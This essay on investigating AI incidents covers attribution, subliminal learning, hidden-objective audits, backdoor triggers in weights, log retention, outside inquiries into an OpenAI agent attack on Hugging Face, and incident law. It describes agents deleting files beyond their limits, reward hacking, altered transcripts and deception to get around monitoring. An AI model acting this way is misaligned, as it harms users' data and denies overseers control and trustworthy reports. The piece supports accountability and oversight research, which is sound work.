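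The formula also assumes a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new episodes as it trains, so removing an early episode would change the later ones. This seriously limits the formula's use for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the suspected causes lie mainly in reinforcement learning.

Attribution may be more reliable for flagging suspicious inputs than for tracing a behaviour to its origin. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used an attribution method to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. In one test, the method was nearly perfect, while two activation-based detectors did little better than chance.

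### Traits that leave no sign in the data

Even someone who read every training example could miss the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues showed this in their 2025 work on subliminal learning. For instance, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, and could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

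Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model. Other researchers have found it in a Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

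If a trait can spread this way, investigators need to know which model produced the training data as well as what the data contains. The developer might have fine-tuned the office agent on harmless-looking text from an older model that already tended to ignore limits. A search for episodes about deleting files would then find nothing, and the tendency would have begun in the older model's training, possibly years earlier.

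### Audits in which the answer is known

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden cause of a model's behaviour. The researchers first trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, which grade answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model learned a more general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

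Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into patterns that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

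This is encouraging evidence that access matters, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The data also contained documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. If a model had learned reward hacking from scored episodes, investigators might find no such documents. The teams would also have needed checkpoints to determine when the model acquired the objective.

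Developers increasingly use AI systems for audits. Hughes and colleagues describe using a trusted model to question the suspect one, and note that some compromised models disclose that they were modified when prompted in the right way. An automated auditor can try many more prompts than a person, but if it has only the replies, it has no more access than the team that failed. It would also be unlikely to find a narrow trigger by chance, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers.

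### What a finding in the weights would prove

Something in the weights may accompany a behaviour without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. Sparse autoencoders revealed internal patterns that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these patterns did not control the switch. Khilar found the same problem in the weights. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

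Investigators therefore need counterfactual tests here too. In *LLM Forensics*, removing certain patterns from the activations suppressed the language switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger. For the office agent, a convincing case would show that the trigger appears in the transcript of 23 June, that the deletions stop without it, and that suppressing the internal pattern stops them even when the trigger is present.

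This would prove that the weights contained the behaviour before the incident and that the trigger set it off. It would not identify who planted the behaviour or show that anyone meant to. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer may include poisoned data by accident.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a backdoor when the method is better at detecting that kind of backdoor. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that the office agent has a backdoor, and they use a scanner that never raises false alarms. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 1.3%. If it detects only 30%, perhaps because the trigger is a rule or the harmful output varies, the probability is still about 7%.

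A clean scan is even weaker evidence against a tendency that nobody planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for memorised poisoned examples, and a model that learned to cheat from ordinary training tasks may have memorised none. Anthropic warns that its probes may have worked so well only because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. OpenAI could scan the stored weights of the internal research model for a planted trigger, but finding none would barely affect the case that reward hacking caused the Hugging Face attack.

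## What must be kept, and who must see it, for these questions to be answerable?

OpenAI kept the weights of the internal research model, so it could still scan them for a planted trigger, but nobody outside the company can because OpenAI has restricted access to them. What an inquiry can find therefore depends on what the developer stored, often months before the incident, and on the terms on which it gives outsiders access.

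### Which record answers which question

Ezell and colleagues trace an incident to a cognitive error in how the agent handles its task, and trace that error to system factors, such as training, and contextual factors, such as false information. For the invented office agent, the system factor was training that had rewarded finishing a job whatever the limits, and the contextual factor was the index agent's wrong reply. The cognitive error was deciding that the folder could be removed. Investigators who examined only that decision would not learn what led to it.

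Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers reported in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how missing records limit an investigation. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would also need the change log for its defences.

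The questions in a post-mortem need different records:

| Question | What investigators need | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| In what order did things happen? | Logs from agents, tools and servers, with a time for every action on one clock | They have to estimate times, as Wijk and colleagues did |
| What did the agent know and do? | The full text the model received, its raw reasoning, its actions and the tools' replies | They often can't tell a misunderstanding from a knowing violation |
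| Did somebody change the system first? | Change logs for the weights, prompts, scaffolding and settings | They may blame the model for a new instruction |
| When did the tendency arise? | Checkpoints and scored training episodes | They can usually say only that it was there by the release |
| What caused the act? | The same weights in runnable form, with the settings, tools and files as they stood | They can compare explanations but not test them |

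Ezell and colleagues cover most of this list. They ask developers to keep change logs and documents about training data and methods, but they don't mention checkpoints or scored training episodes, which matter most for establishing when a tendency began. They also ask for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the office agent, that means a record of what was on the drive at each stage, which investigators would need to rebuild the drive and resample the deletion.

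### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation requires it. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In 2025, when they wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

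A 30-day retention period would have been too short for the office agent. The firm noticed the loss of the contracts on 23 June, 48 days after the agent emptied the folder of duplicates. By then, the transcript of 6 May and the reasoning of 17 April would have been gone. The drive's log might still have shown when the earlier deletion happened, but it could not have shown whether the agent had registered the limit.

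Storage costs are a weak reason for a large developer to delete such records. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 64 checkpoints would cost about $2,560 a month. A million transcripts of a million tokens each, at four bytes per token, would cost about $80 a month. The roughly $400,000 in credits that Wijk and colleagues used in six days would pay for storing the checkpoints for 13 years. Full copies of sandboxes take up more space. If an evaluation launches 20,000 agents, each with a 10-gigabyte sandbox, the copies fill 200 terabytes. Recording the time of each action costs almost nothing, and would have spared the Hugging Face inquiry much of its work on timestamps.

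Privacy is a better reason to delete records, because transcripts can contain users' personal details, medical questions or business secrets. Ezell and colleagues propose publishing redacted logs and giving investigators fuller ones on request, with anonymised user and session identifiers. This doesn't help when a developer has promised a customer to store nothing, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some approved customers. If the office agent ran under such an agreement, the firm would have to keep its own logs.

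The privacy argument is much weaker for training and testing, where the "user" is usually a program. The episodes behind the intrusion into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own evaluations. They contained stolen credentials and other people's data, but OpenAI could restrict access to that material or remove it from the copies most readers see. A developer can therefore have good reasons to delete customers' conversations after a month and still keep training episodes for years.

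### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Responders have to stop a dangerous agent quickly, but doing so can destroy evidence or put it out of reach. OpenAI changed its package server on 6 July, which left the outside investigators without the old board's messages. It also encrypted the internal research model, so even its own researchers cannot run it.

Encrypting a model is far better than deleting it, because the company can reverse the decision. But while the model is encrypted, nobody can run the tests that might explain the attack. Some of those tests carry little risk. For example, investigators could use a machine with no network connection to resample an agent's decision to join the attack, without running any command it writes. Longer tests, in which the model acts over many steps, would need simulated tools and tighter isolation.

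The Democratic congressman Greg Casar has asked Anthropic about the internal research model involved in one of its own incidents, and whether the company will hold back comparable training runs until METR finishes its review. He also asked again whether anyone had collected the network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them, which Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed. Those logs could show when a model first reached the open internet, so investigators would not have to rely on the model's own account of where it was.

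Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Such an order can protect the old server's storage, but it cannot recover anything that container resets erased during the attack.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had itself contributed to the misbehaviour.

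The agreement left out three topics that METR had previously proposed for such inquiries: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The researchers could therefore examine the agents' conduct and the task that provoked it, but not the system factors. However many transcripts they read, they had no mandate to determine when the tendency began.

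Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

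Critics say this was not an independent investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read the records. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to one week. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last week, so the criticism is fair in substance.

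Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive in a letter of 9 September whether the company had refused the investigators any information. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to the letter, the researchers suggest OpenAI knew of this by June and cut off the agents' access. If so, the company had evidence of a wider pattern when it agreed to terms that excluded the question.

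Wijk and colleagues reply that OpenAI was very forthcoming within those terms. The company had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They think the inquiry set an excellent precedent and that companies should bring in outsiders early. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest, since METR depends on good relations with AI companies and the researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

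The investigators found things that were awkward for OpenAI, including the 96 altered transcripts, so their conclusions about the July attack deserve a good deal of trust. But investigators who need a company's consent for their next inquiry are not independent in the way an air accident investigator is. OpenAI also chose the questions, so readers can't infer anything about training or earlier incidents from the report's failure to mention them.

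### Later agreements and the problem of trade secrets

According to The Decoder, the standard METR set out in July calls for outside researchers to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and access to the models and the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR would also like ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without part of its training data. METR accepts that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

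Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September 2026, comes closer to this standard than OpenAI's did. Anthropic says that the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and that the two sides can extend it. It allows employees to share confidential information and gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can use those transcripts to look for earlier cases and find out whether the known incidents were part of a pattern. Whether it can date the tendency will depend on its access to checkpoints and training episodes.

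Even when reviewers have good access, the public may not see the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For a later study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR obtained the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

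Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Those are serious reasons to redact a study of research speed. But in an inquiry into misbehaviour, the cause is most likely to be found in the training methods, so redacting them could hide the main finding. A reasonable compromise is to show the investigators everything and let them publish their conclusions and a description of what the developer withheld from publication.

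Under that compromise, readers have to trust the investigators, so any other business the investigators have with the developer matters a great deal. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company being evaluated.

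On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the AI evaluation organisation Transluce. Depending on the evaluation, they can get access to checkpoints and training data, which are needed to trace a tendency to its origin. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will test claims including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

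### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes.

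These duties have little practical effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that tidies a shared drive would probably not count as high-risk anyway. If the firm followed the six-month rule voluntarily, it would still have the transcript of 6 May, but the rule covers operating logs, not records of the training episode from the previous November. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, the stage at which the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began.

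Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. They point out that the EU had not yet explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use.

In the United States, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it's unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion would qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January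 2027.

At the federal level, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills from July, one that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require security audits by accredited auditors. Blumenthal has his own bill for mandatory independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September, where a researcher who had investigated the incident was due to speak. OpenAI has asked Congress to require developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

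The White House has also acted without a new statute. In October it required AI companies to notify victims and remedy incidents involving their models, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, though the legal basis is unclear. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, leading developers committed to outside auditors.

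Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that the United States needs a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and testimony. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Such a body could have demanded the old server's messages and had experts test the research model in an isolated environment. But it could not have recovered a transcript that a developer had already deleted, so developers would also need to be required to keep evidence.
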